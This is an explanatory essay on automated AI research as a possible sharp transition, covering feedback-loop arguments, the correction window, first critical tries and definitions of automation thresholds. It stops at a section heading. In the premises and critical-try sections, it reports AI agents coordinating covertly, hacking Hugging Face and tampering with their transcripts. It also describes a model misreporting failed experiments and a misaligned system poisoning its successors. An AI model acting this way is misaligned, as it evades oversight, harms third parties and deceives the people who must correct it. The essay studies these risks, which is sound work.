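# Automated AI research as a possible sharp transition in AI progress

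## AI research and the idea of automating it

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to develop AI, which involves proposing ideas, writing code, running experiments, analysing the results and deciding what to try next. The leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, employ thousands of people for this work. If AI systems took over most of it, better AI would do more and better research, which would produce better AI. Researchers call this a feedback loop. They call its extreme form, in which years of AI progress happen in months or less, an intelligence explosion. Whether the loop could become that strong depends a good deal on how AI research works in practice, including how people and machines divide the work and how much time is spent waiting.

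### One idea, from proposal to release

Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model (a program that learns to predict and produce text) would learn more if it trained on the most carefully written documents last, instead of training on all documents in random order. Developing this proposal takes almost nothing but labour, because the researcher has to read, argue with colleagues and judge that the idea deserves attention before many others. The main delay is the wait for a share of the company's chips.

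Writing the code is also labour, but humans do less and less of it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), by more than twenty researchers from universities, institutes and AI companies, reports that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them.

Next, as a small experiment, the researcher trains two small models, changing only the order of the documents, and compares how well they predict text that neither was trained on. Any gain might depend on some other setting, so the researcher runs many more comparisons. *When AI starts writing itself*, a 2025 article in Transformer, describes this as painstaking work that involves adjusting settings, running thousands of tests and comparing outputs. People design and interpret the comparisons, and wait while the chips do the training. The chips are sometimes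 idle too. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) list pauses between runs, failed jobs and debugging as reasons why a chip does less calculation in research than in a final training run.

A change that improves a small model may not improve a large one, and some changes help only large models. Chan and colleagues note that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, improves results greatly when training uses a lot of computing power but only modestly when it uses little. The company therefore repeats the comparison at several larger sizes and extrapolates from the trend. Before committing to a final model, it also does "derisking runs" to check whether the planned changes work together. Larger tests use more chips for longer, so the company can test fewer ideas at larger sizes and needs experienced people to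 choose them.

The main training run combines the new document order with many other changes that passed testing. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, probably from May to September 2024. At $2 per chip-hour, running 70,000 chips for 120 days would cost about $400 million. Staff watch for hardware faults and signs that the training is going wrong, but this stage consists almost entirely of running the chips and waiting.

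Further training turns the resulting text predictor into a useful assistant or agent. Staff write example answers and build tasks, along with programs that check the results. The model then makes many attempts at each task, and the training procedure reinforces whatever led to success. Much of the computing power goes into generating these attempts, and training is slow when a single attempt takes an hour.

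Evaluation mostly takes labour and calendar time. Testers run the model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems, and look for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour. Arguments about the pace of AI often use two summary measures. The time horizon, introduced by the evaluation organisation METR, is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model. Neither measures alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend, so a misaligned system may score very well on both.

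Staff can usually use a new model before the public does. Internal use requires chips to run the model, but Chan and colleagues point out that a company can put an improved system to work on research almost immediately, whereas better hardware takes years of manufacturing and construction. The model produced by the document-order experiment, for example, can help write the code for the next experiment. Releasing a model to customers also requires labour to build and support products, and a large, continuing supply of chips.

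### Where progress comes from

Part of the improvement from one generation of models to the next comes from more computing power. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has historically trained each whole-number generation of GPT with about 100 times as much computing power as the one before, although GPT-5 broke the pattern. The supply of chips has grown to match. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's capacity at the equivalent of about 103,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, a 17-fold increase in two years.

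Software progress is improvement on fixed hardware, and it comes from better algorithms, data, training methods and tools. The document-order idea would count as software progress. The term covers both efficiency, where a new system does what an old one did with less computing power, and capability, where a new system does what no earlier one could. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how a single measure should weigh the two. For efficiency alone, they use an estimate that software improvements halve the computing power needed to train a model to a given level about every 4.5 months, which is a roughly sixfold reduction over a year. The price of running a model at a fixed level of ability has fallen even faster on some tasks, by between 9 and 900 times a year, though cheaper hardware explains part of this.

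Data is harder to classify. Chan and colleagues count better data as software progress, including the synthetic examples that companies produce with their own models. But better methods don't increase the amount of human writing on the internet. Software and hardware progress are also hard to separate. The transformer was a software advance, but most of its benefit appeared only once companies had the computing power to train large models. Anyone who credits the whole gain to ideas will overestimate what ideas could achieve with a fixed supply of chips.

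### Three uses of computing power

An AI company uses its chips to run experiments, train final models and run finished models (inference). In 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development and $1.8 billion on inference, by Epoch AI's estimate. Only about a tenth of the $5 billion went to the final training runs of released models. Denain and Wu found the same pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they went public. Final runs took about 23% and 12% of their research and development computing, respectively.

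The remainder includes synthetic data and unreleased models as well as experiments. The figures measure spending, not computation, and OpenAI's are based on investor documents that included projections for the last months of 2024. Even so, the gap is wide enough to conclude that most of the computing power behind a new model goes to work other than the final training run, much of it to working out what that run should be.

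Epoch AI reports that by 2025 OpenAI was dividing its computing capacity about evenly between inference and R&D. Automation makes that division harder to interpret. An AI agent that codes the document-order experiment is a trained model in use, so its chips count as inference, but it does what used to be a researcher's job. The company then has to share its chips among customers, automated researchers and their experiments. Outsiders know little about how companies make this split, and Chan and colleagues say that better estimates of the feedback loop would require data on it.

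### Machines that design machines

The mathematician Irving John Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, gave the classic description of the loop in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though most writers date it to 1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Later writers often leave out that condition when they quote the passage. Good supported building the machine, and he opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building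 it early.

His argument leaves open how much better each new machine would be and how long it would take to design. If each round brought half the improvement of the one before, the improvements would continue forever, but their total would never exceed twice the first.

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on a blog whether such a loop would be fast, and whether it would be local, carrying one project far ahead of the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which repeatedly uses its tools to improve those same tools and keeps the results to itself until it can dominate most industries. He then turned to the real case of Douglas Engelbart, who understood by 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In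 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext in San Francisco. If a head start on mutually improving tools were enough, the team should have pulled away from everyone else, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson argued that effective tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He also expected information leaks to keep any leader's advantage small, because rivals copy what works.

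Yudkowsky accepted all the factors Hanson listed as affecting how far one competitor pulls ahead of the others, and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next effort. He focused mostly on this and on how early wins make later wins easier, and thought they explained why human brains had taken over while Engelbart had not. Hanson replied that he was unsure what recursivity meant and did not see why AI systems should accumulate advantages faster than human teams with tools.

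Engelbart's mouse made engineers somewhat faster, but they still had to invent the next tool themselves, whereas an AI system that does research also does the inventing. His story is therefore better evidence about AI as an aid to researchers than about full automation, the point at which AI systems can do every AI research task at least as well as the human staff of a leading company. Hanson's remarks on leaks are a reason to doubt that one company would get far ahead of the others, but they don't cast doubt on whether the whole industry could speed up together.

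In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) recast the dispute as a question about returns, meaning how much additional intellectual work a system gets back when it invests its work in better algorithms or more computing power. The philosopher David Chalmers had identified the same gap in Good's reasoning. The argument for an explosion depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that a given increase in a designer's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

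Yudkowsky illustrated why the size of the return matters with the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942. In a pile of uranium, *k* is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron brings about. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows exponentially if it is above 1. The Chicago pile had a *k* of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge after a delay, and the pile could not sustain itself without them. With the same *k* from immediate neutrons alone, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky did not offer the pile as evidence that AI behaves like uranium. The example does separate two things that Good did not distinguish in his argument, the return from each round and the time a round takes. In AI research, a training run of several months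 is one such delay.

Yudkowsky then laid out three possibilities. If *k* is below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". For example, if *w* units of work on self-improvement return only ln(*w*) units, an investment of 1,000 returns about 6.908. Reinvesting that raises the return to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing. If *k* is just above 1, the result is "intelligence combustion", a view he attributed to Hanson without Hanson's confirmation. In this case, the world economy contributes far more to AI progress than any single AI system does, and growth rises smoothly to a much higher rate, which leaves people some chance to react. An "intelligence explosion" requires a *k* well above 1. Yudkowsky argued for this case on the grounds that human evolution produced large gains in cognitive ability without exponentially more selection, and that human inventors could never reinvest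 their discoveries in faster or larger brains.

These arguments draw on computer science, economic history and the fossil record. Yudkowsky called his summary of the evolutionary evidence incredibly oversimplified. He left the size of the returns an open problem and asked each side to state its assumptions precisely enough that historical observations could refute them.

In 2008 Hanson imagined a company with a plan for runaway self-improvement. According to Transformer, OpenAI's 2023 safety framework treated a model that improves itself as a danger to watch for, but two years later the company had target dates for automating research. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in autumn 2025 that he expected AI systems to work at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and to do more advanced research by March 2028, according to The Information. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI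 considers the first goal met by its own measures and is keeping the second date for an "automated AI researcher". Pachocki also co-wrote a paper with Chan and colleagues that urges governments to prepare for an intelligence explosion.

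## The argument and its premises

The case for treating automated AI research as a turning point for safety combines claims about speed with claims about human control. It has four premises:

1. AI systems will come to do most AI research.
2. The feedback loop will then make AI progress much faster.
3. Human understanding of the systems will not keep up.
4. The correction window will therefore shrink. (This is the time in which people can still find and fix an error in an AI system before it causes irreversible harm or passes to the system's successors.)

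If all four premises hold, the period in which AI systems take over AI research matters more for safety than other periods with similar gains in capability. Tom Davidson, who studies intelligence explosions at the non-profit Forethought, told Transformer that caution matters most in the period when the most extreme risks from AI emerge. Automated research would speed up that period.

The expected speed-up comes from the size of the automated workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems reach expert level, one company's current chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with thousands of human staff today, provided the systems need about as much computing power to run as today's. They also point out that progress would probably slow dramatically if companies had a tenth as many researchers. This suggests that adding researchers would speed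 progress up, but it is weaker evidence for that, because ten times as many researchers would have to share the same chips for their experiments.

### How the premises depend on each other

Progress can't speed up in this way unless AI systems do most of the research, so premise 2 depends on premise 1. The loss of understanding has two possible causes. First, new systems may arrive before people have studied the old ones. Second, Chan and colleagues argue that as people do less of the research, they lose both the opportunity and the expertise to find problems. The second cause could occur even if progress didn't speed up.

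An example with invented figures shows how each cause affects the correction window. Suppose a flaw in training makes a model misreport some failed experiments, and the company will finish the model's successor in eight months. Researchers who read the experiment logs themselves notice the flaw after one month and have seven months to fix it. If AI agents read the logs and people see only summaries, people might take six months to notice, which leaves them two months even though progress is no faster. If people still read the logs but progress is three times as fast, the successor takes less than three months, and they have less than two months to fix the flaw. If both happen, the company finishes the successor before anyone notices the flaw.

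A weaker argument still holds if AI research never speeds up sharply but human understanding still falls behind. Companies would gradually hand their research to systems they understand less and less, and errors could pass from one generation of systems to the next. But governments and companies would have years to notice the trend, and could slow the handover or pay for better oversight. The danger would also be spread over a long period of AI development, which weakens the claim that one period matters much more than the rest.

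Even a great speed-up reduces how much work people can do within the correction window only if AI capabilities speed up more than that work does. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) notes that the feedback loop may speed up AI capabilities relative to technical safety research, deliberation inside the company and society's ability to understand and respond. If all of these accelerated equally, people would have fewer months but would do more safety work in each one.

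Chan and colleagues accept that AI could speed up safety research too, and that defence might keep pace with attack in mostly digital fields such as computer security. They expect defence to lag where it depends on physical work. AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, for example, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one person at a time. Alignment research is mostly digital, which is some reason to think it could keep up. But people still have to decide whether to trust the results, and faster research won't by itself speed up that decision.

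### Three meanings of "sharp"

People who disagree about whether the transition would be sharp often mean different things by a sharp transition. They may mean a jump in capability, a change in the rate of progress, or a change in who does the research.

If an index of AI capability rose 15 points a year for several years and then 45 points a year, its monthly rise would go from 1.25 points to 3.75. A chart of the index would bend without jumping. But progress that used to take a year would take four months. A six-month safety review that used to end with the best systems 7.5 points ahead of the one under review would end with them 22.5 points ahead, which is a year and a half of progress at the old rate.

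AI can also take over the research from people while the index keeps rising at 15 points a year. Chan and colleagues note that in many sciences a constant rate of progress has required more and more research labour, because researchers find the easier ideas first. Automated researchers might add only enough labour to keep progress at the same rate. An outsider who looked only at the index would then see nothing unusual, even if a company's staff had gone from making nearly all the research decisions to making hardly any.

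None of the four premises requires a jump in AI capability. Premise 2 requires a change in the rate of progress, and premise 3 could be true even if the only change is in who does the work. Evidence that capability improves smoothly therefore does little to refute the argument, although it counts against scenarios in which a system becomes superhuman overnight.

### The first critical try

In *AGI Ruin*, a list of dangers on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, Yudkowsky argues that alignment has to succeed on the "first critical try", the first time people operate an AI system intelligent enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned. People can learn from weaker systems beforehand, but nobody would be left to learn from a failure at that level. He thinks ordinary science would solve alignment if people had a hundred years and unlimited retries.

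Yudkowsky also expects that a fast gain in capability would break many safety properties at about the same time. His evidence is human evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants. For most of history, people's desires led them to have enough children. Then technology advanced very quickly by evolutionary standards, and people invented contraception, which let them satisfy those desires without having children. This is a single case, and natural selection differs from AI training in many ways. Yudkowsky replies that human evolution is the only known case in which an optimising process has produced general intelligence.

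The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, separates two claims that people often conflate. The first is that nobody can learn from a fatal failure, which is true of any fatal failure, including unknowingly drinking poisoned water. The second is that experience in safer conditions won't teach people enough to succeed the first time. This second claim makes the argument frightening, and it is much harder to establish. The moon landing, for example, worked on the first try because engineers had learned enough from lower-stakes tests.

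Carlsmith places the critical try at the first point when AI systems could take over the world if they chose to. A single system might be able to do this, or several might, either by coordinating or by seeking power separately at around the same time. He thinks people can and should prevent any one system from reaching that position. Coordination is harder to rule out, since the defences against a powerful AI system will probably include other AI systems.

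Automated research is a candidate for the critical try for several reasons. AI systems that can do all of a company's research can build systems more capable than themselves, which is one of Yudkowsky's examples of a dangerous level. They also work on the code and data that shape the next model, and Chan and colleagues warn that a misaligned system could use this access to "poison" the development of its successors. The company would probably also rely on the same systems for some of its safety research, so an error in them could prevent the company from detecting it.

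In a later essay, *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky gives an example of an error of this last kind. Engineers could correct mistakes in the software of NASA's Viking 1 lander on Mars by sending updates from Earth. In November 1982, an update meant to fix a battery problem accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive updates, and NASA never regained contact.

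Still, an AI could be able to do AI research without being able to defeat humanity. The critical try might come several generations later, in which case automated research would be the stage at which people lose control over what goes into that try. A reader's comment on *Irretrievability* similarly argues that most hopeful plans involve handing safety work to AI systems, and that such plans contain several moments that could count as the first critical try.

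Critics of Yudkowsky reply that gradual progress allows more than one attempt. Clara Collier's *More Was Possible*, a review of his book with Nate Soares, argues that this follows even if progress is fairly fast, as long as it is continuous. She later clarified, in response to the rebuttal *Contra Collier on IABIED*, that she thinks gradual progress might be enough to keep people safe, not that it certainly would be. Yudkowsky answers with the example of the fall of France in 1940. German battalions crossed the border in a continuous stream, but France had no time to learn from the first and rebuild its defences before the next arrived.

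Continuity alone doesn't settle this dispute. If an index rises smoothly at 45 points a year, people get a warning at every level, but they can use a warning only if they understand it and act before the index rises much further. Chan and colleagues report that in a recent incident, about 1,200 OpenAI agents, each assigned to work on security tests in isolation, coordinated over a makeshift message board, hacked into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. People found out and could study what had happened, as gradualists would expect. But the agents had also found a way to coordinate that their developer had not intended, which makes Carlsmith's group scenarios hard to rule out. Nobody in this debate has measured how much people can learn from such failures about far more capable systems.

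### The gradualist answers

Gradualists have an answer to each premise. They say that AI will take over research task by task, and that people will keep the hardest parts, such as judging which ideas are worth testing, for a long time. They expect diminishing returns, scarce computing power and long training runs to offset much of the speed-up from extra labour. They say that people can supervise research without understanding every step if they have good tests and trustworthy AI assistants. They also think there will be chances to correct errors, because small steps produce survivable ones and AI will speed up fixing them.

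Some confident versions of these answers now look wrong. In 2025 Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, told Transformer that AI was very far from doing even fairly simple software engineering on its own. A year later, Chan and colleagues reported that the best systems complete AI research tasks that take experts hours to days. Erdil's other claim, that full automation would be vastly harder, is still open. Chan and colleagues also note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete.

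### Who accepts the argument

The September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues has 22 authors. They include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, who have all won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize. They also include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, the philosopher Hilary Greaves, the economist Anton Korinek and Davidson.

They are most confident about premise 1, that AI is on track to automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it. On premise 2, they claim only that an intelligence explosion is possible, based on preliminary and partly mixed evidence, and they say that productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed to start one. The dangers they describe if it happens include weaker oversight, less time to respond, and a concentration of power that could let one state or company overwhelm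 the others. They want governments to get more information about automation inside companies, develop ways to constrain it, and prepare for its effects.

Several of the authors work for companies that could attract investment by persuading people that automated research is near. But they also ask governments to consider putting independent auditors inside those companies and limiting how fast capabilities may grow, which makes it less likely that the paper is meant as advertising. Readers can't tell from a joint paper how strongly each author believes each claim.

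*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews held in August and September 2025 with the 25 researchers who agreed, out of 182 invited. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were in academia, three were elsewhere in industry and two were at non-profits. The interviewers asked them how AI would speed up AI research, whether an intelligence explosion would follow, whether companies would release the systems involved, and what risks and remedies they saw.

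| View | Participants, out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Automating AI research is among the most severe and urgent AI risks | 20 |
| It would amplify other AI risks | 18 |
| AI will progress from coding help to autonomous research | 17 |
| AI development could outpace people's ability to understand or control it | 17 |
| Technical limits are a reason to doubt explosive growth | 16 |
| AI systems designing ever better successors is not a realistic prospect | 2 |

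Seventeen participants worried about falling behind and 16 doubted explosive growth, so at least eight must have held both views. Their position resembles the weaker argument, in which people lose control of the technology without an intelligence explosion.

Researchers at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automation, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Participants at the companies attributed their view to their own experience of fast progress, but also said that strong believers often leave academia to work there. More sceptical participants pointed out that the companies have reasons to exaggerate. One company researcher said the change is gradual and already under way, and rejected the idea that somebody will one day get self-improvement working all at once.

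These counts reflect the opinions of people who have thought about the subject and may not represent the whole field. Field and colleagues recruited many participants through their publications on it or through personal contacts, and the first author alone identified the themes in the transcripts. One result also differs between sections of the paper. According to the abstract, 17 of 25 participants expected companies to increasingly reserve such systems for internal or government use, but in the detailed results only half of the 20 who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep them internal.

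The interviewers also defined the systems in question loosely, as able to "meaningfully contribute" to developing leading AI models. They adapted this definition from a stricter one, under which a system could replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company. A good coding assistant might meet the looser definition but fall far short of the stricter one, so two participants could agree that automation was coming while having very different systems in mind.

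## What counts as automated AI research

People use "automated AI research" for very different situations, from a company whose researchers hand their coding to AI agents to one that no longer needs human researchers. Most definitions are based on how independently AI works, how much of the research it does, or how much faster AI progress becomes. AI could meet one of these definitions without meeting another. For example, it could do nearly all the work under close supervision, or work alone without speeding up progress.

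### How independently AI works

OpenAI's two public goals are mostly about how independently an AI system can do research. *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a "research intern" as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. The "automated AI researcher" planned for March 2028 would work under human supervision to advance both deep learning and alignment. The change from "direction" to "supervision" suggests that the system would choose more of its own work and people would check it. OpenAI gives no task length or success rate for the second goal, so outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the company had met it.

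Anthropic's R&D Automation Index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI at AL3 does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5 it would, without human involvement, find a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution. Anthropic rates its work using Slack messages and other internal records, and reports the share at each level. In August 2026, 26% was at AL4.

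A model needs permission as well as ability to reach AL5. If Anthropic required a person to approve every deployment, its Claude models could not reach AL5 on deployment tasks, however capable they became.

### How much of the research AI does

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, divides AI research into coding and "research taste", which is skill at setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) counts an AI as an automated coder if a leading AI project could dismiss all its human coders, run copies of the AI on 5% of its computing power, and progress as fast as it would with human coders and no AI. This definition covers only coding, so people could still choose every experiment.

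The next milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, makes all human researchers obsolete. It can do everything an automated coder can, and its research taste matches what the project would have if every human researcher were as skilled as the best one. It must do this with at most 1% of the company's computing power. A superintelligent AI researcher exceeds the best human researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median. If the best researcher were three standard deviations above the median, this system would be nine above the median. The group's last two milestones concern AI that matches or far exceeds the best people at nearly all mental work, so they go well beyond AI research.

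These names have changed meaning. In AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, an earlier work by some of the same forecasters, a "superhuman coder" had to complete coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. A "superhuman AI researcher" also had to be 30 times as fast and 30 times as numerous as the people it replaced. The 2025 model dropped that requirement for the researcher, so older and newer forecasts of when it will arrive are not directly comparable.

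METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses a single share, 99% of AI research and development, and treats taste and engineering as one skill. Any such figure depends on what one counts. OpenAI sorted its coding agents' output into six phases of research, which Epoch AI calls decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the tokens (small pieces of text) that the agents produced. But a decision to abandon a project can fit in one sentence, while its code may run to thousands of lines. AI could therefore do 99% of the work, measured by volume of text, while people made every important decision.

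The researcher Ajeya Cotra defines three milestones by what would happen to a field if its people or AI systems left, rather than by counting tasks (quoted in Cunningham, 2026, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*). At "adequacy", AI systems can just barely keep the field going without people. At "parity", losing the AI systems would slow the field more than losing all the people. At "supremacy", the field would become more productive if the people left. These milestones capture how much the people matter, but they are hard to test directly because a company is unlikely to stop all its researchers from working.

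A company that fully automates its research could replace each researcher with one slightly better system or with a million much better ones. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) therefore specifies the amount of labour in its definition of ASARA, short for "AI Systems for AI R&D Automation". Under this definition, AI can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems that each think 30 times as fast, which provides 900 times the labour. An earlier definition by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson required only that the systems could substitute for any remote research worker at the leading companies.

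Forethought ranks ASARA below AI 2027's superhuman AI researcher, which would match ASARA in speed and number but be as capable as the best human researcher. Forethought considers this worth much more than 30 average researchers. The newer superhuman AI researcher is harder to compare with ASARA, because it has better taste but need not be as fast or as numerous.

### How much faster progress becomes

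OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for AI self-improvement, defined mainly by AI's effect on research. A model reaches the High level if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" would, compared with their work in 2024. OpenAI must then meet a stricter security standard.

A model reaches the Critical level if it is capable of "recursively self improving (i.e., fully automated AI R&D)". OpenAI accepts either of two indicators as proof:

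- The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent".
- The lagging indicator is that the model causes "a generational model improvement", such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. It has to do this "sustainably for several months".

OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the faster pace, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024. At the Critical level, it commits to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. It says it worries that new risks could appear faster than its current oversight could identify and reduce them.

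One indicator could be met without the other. Progress might become five times as fast while people still made the main decisions, so research would not be fully automated in the ordinary sense. Or a superhuman agent might exist but speed up progress only slightly because the company lacked the chips to test its ideas.

Anthropic's test is a sustained twofold acceleration, or two years of progress in one. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an online critique, argues that OpenAI's fivefold threshold is too permissive by comparison. It also points out that OpenAI judges its own compliance and does not define "generational improvement" or "several months". The leading indicator also gives little warning because, according to the post, it is triggered only once AI already outperforms the best human researchers.

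The critique proposes a halt when an independent body measures METR's 50% time horizon at two months, or roughly 340 hours of work. An outside body could check this more easily than a company's pace of research, but the tests would have to improve a great deal first. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR's finding that a 2026 model, Claude Mythos Preview, could work for "at least" 16 hours, which was already near the upper limit of what METR could measure without new tasks.

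Speed thresholds have the important advantage that they can register an acceleration before research is fully automated. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) criticises an Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility of such an early acceleration.

OpenAI's wording may change, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company is rewriting the framework. In its later proposal for industry standards, *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI favours thresholds based on perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text) and other evaluations. To go past the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that people can still monitor its models. Neither the thresholds nor this requirement depends directly on how much research AI does.

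### Recursive self-improvement

"Recursive self-improvement" causes more confusion than any of these thresholds. In a research note for METR, two of its researchers explain that everyone uses the term for some feedback from better models to further improvements, but that people mean three different claims by it:

- **There is any feedback at all.** The note lists the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk among those who use the term this way. If AI tools help a company finish its next model in 11 months instead of 12, that is enough.
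- **The feedback makes growth faster than exponential.** The AI researcher Nathan Lambert reserves the term for this. Under exponential growth, each doubling of capability takes the same time. Here each doubling takes less time than the last, for example 12 months, then 9, then 7.
- **AI improves itself without people.** Marina Favaro and Jack Clark use this meaning in *When AI builds itself*, where the term refers to a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously.

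The second and third claims don't imply each other. An AI system could build its successor alone but take two years to do it, and progress could accelerate while people kept making the main decisions. Technical work by the researchers behind the note avoids the term and examines whether the feedback is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration".

Even one person may use the term in several senses. In a newsletter quoted by Cunningham, Clark separates a "maximalist" version, in which AI designs its successor autonomously, from a "prosaic" one, in which AI companies' productivity speeds up and the gains compound. OpenAI's Critical level combines the two, because it equates recursive self-improvement with full automation but accepts a speed-up as proof.

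Some disagreements also look larger than they are because people use the same terms to mean different things. In Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, calls it "nonsense" that AI will start producing better and better AI by itself. He also says that self-improving computer systems have existed for decades. The two statements are consistent if the first is about autonomous research and the second is about programs that use feedback to improve their own performance.

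An older meaning is narrower than all three. Lermen argues in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly* that when Yudkowsky discussed the idea in 2008, he meant a system that rewrites the algorithm it runs on. The online post *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* calls this "hard" self-improvement and calls replacing human AI researchers with AI ones "easy" self-improvement. The difference matters for alignment because a system in the post's hard version keeps exactly the same memories and goals, whereas AI researchers that train a new model have no guarantee that it will share theirs. They would have to solve the problem of giving it the right goals, much as human researchers do now.

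### Three hard cases

The table lists the main thresholds roughly from easiest to hardest and applies them to three imaginary companies. At company A, AI writes all the code but people choose the experiments. At company B, AI does everything except approve large training runs. At company C, AI does 95% of research tasks but progress is no faster than before.

| Threshold | Mainly measures | Company A | Company B | Company C |
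|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research intern | Independence | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| OpenAI's High level | Help to researchers | Probably | Probably | Unclear |
| Anthropic's twofold acceleration | Speed | If progress doubles | If progress doubles | No |
| Automated coder | Share of coding | Yes | Yes | If AI does all the coding |
| OpenAI's automated AI researcher | Independence | No | Yes | Unclear |
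| METR's 99% automation | Share of research | No | Yes | No |
| ASARA | Share and amount of labour | No | If labour rises 900-fold | No |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Share and quality | No | If it matches the best people | No |
| OpenAI's Critical level | Superhuman ability or speed | If progress is five times as fast | If either indicator is met | Only with a superhuman agent |
| AL5 for all research | Independence | No | No | No |

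The order involves some guesswork, particularly for the speed thresholds, because nobody knows how much automation a given speed-up would require.

Company A is the closest to current practice. AI already writes most of the code at leading companies, but no system they have disclosed sets its own research agenda, according to *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). People at company A have to understand the results of one experiment well enough to choose the next, so they regularly have a chance to notice problems, although they may miss errors in code they never read. The company's automation is too limited for the full argument about a sharp transition to apply, because people still choose the direction of the research.

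Company B fails the strictest tests of independence, but the argument is about companies like it. Its one human decision protects people only if the person approving a run understands what the AI systems propose to train. If that person sees only a summary written by the same systems, the approval adds a delay but little oversight. A company could also easily avoid a rule that applied only to "fully autonomous" research by adding one human signature.

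Approval delays matter more as research speeds up. A one-week approval adds 5% to the development time of a model generation that takes 20 weeks, but 25% to one that takes four. Forethought assumes in its forecasts that nobody pauses development to understand it, make it safe or assess legal risks, so the forecasts would overstate the pace at a company that took such approvals seriously.

Company C shows why the share of tasks automated is a poor measure of how fast research progresses. The remaining 5% of tasks may take most of the time, the company may be waiting for chips, or AI might be doing just enough to keep progress from slowing down. In each case, the company doesn't support the claim that automation makes progress much faster, though it fits the weaker argument, which doesn't require acceleration.

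For the full argument, ASARA is the most useful of these thresholds. It includes choosing experiments, specifies how much labour AI provides, and leaves open how much faster progress would become. The last point matters because the argument is that automation causes acceleration. If the definition of automation included a fivefold speed-up, this would be true by definition. ASARA does not measure how well people understand the research. A company could have ASARA whether or not anyone on its staff could explain why its latest model was built the way it was.

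## How much AI research is automated in 2026

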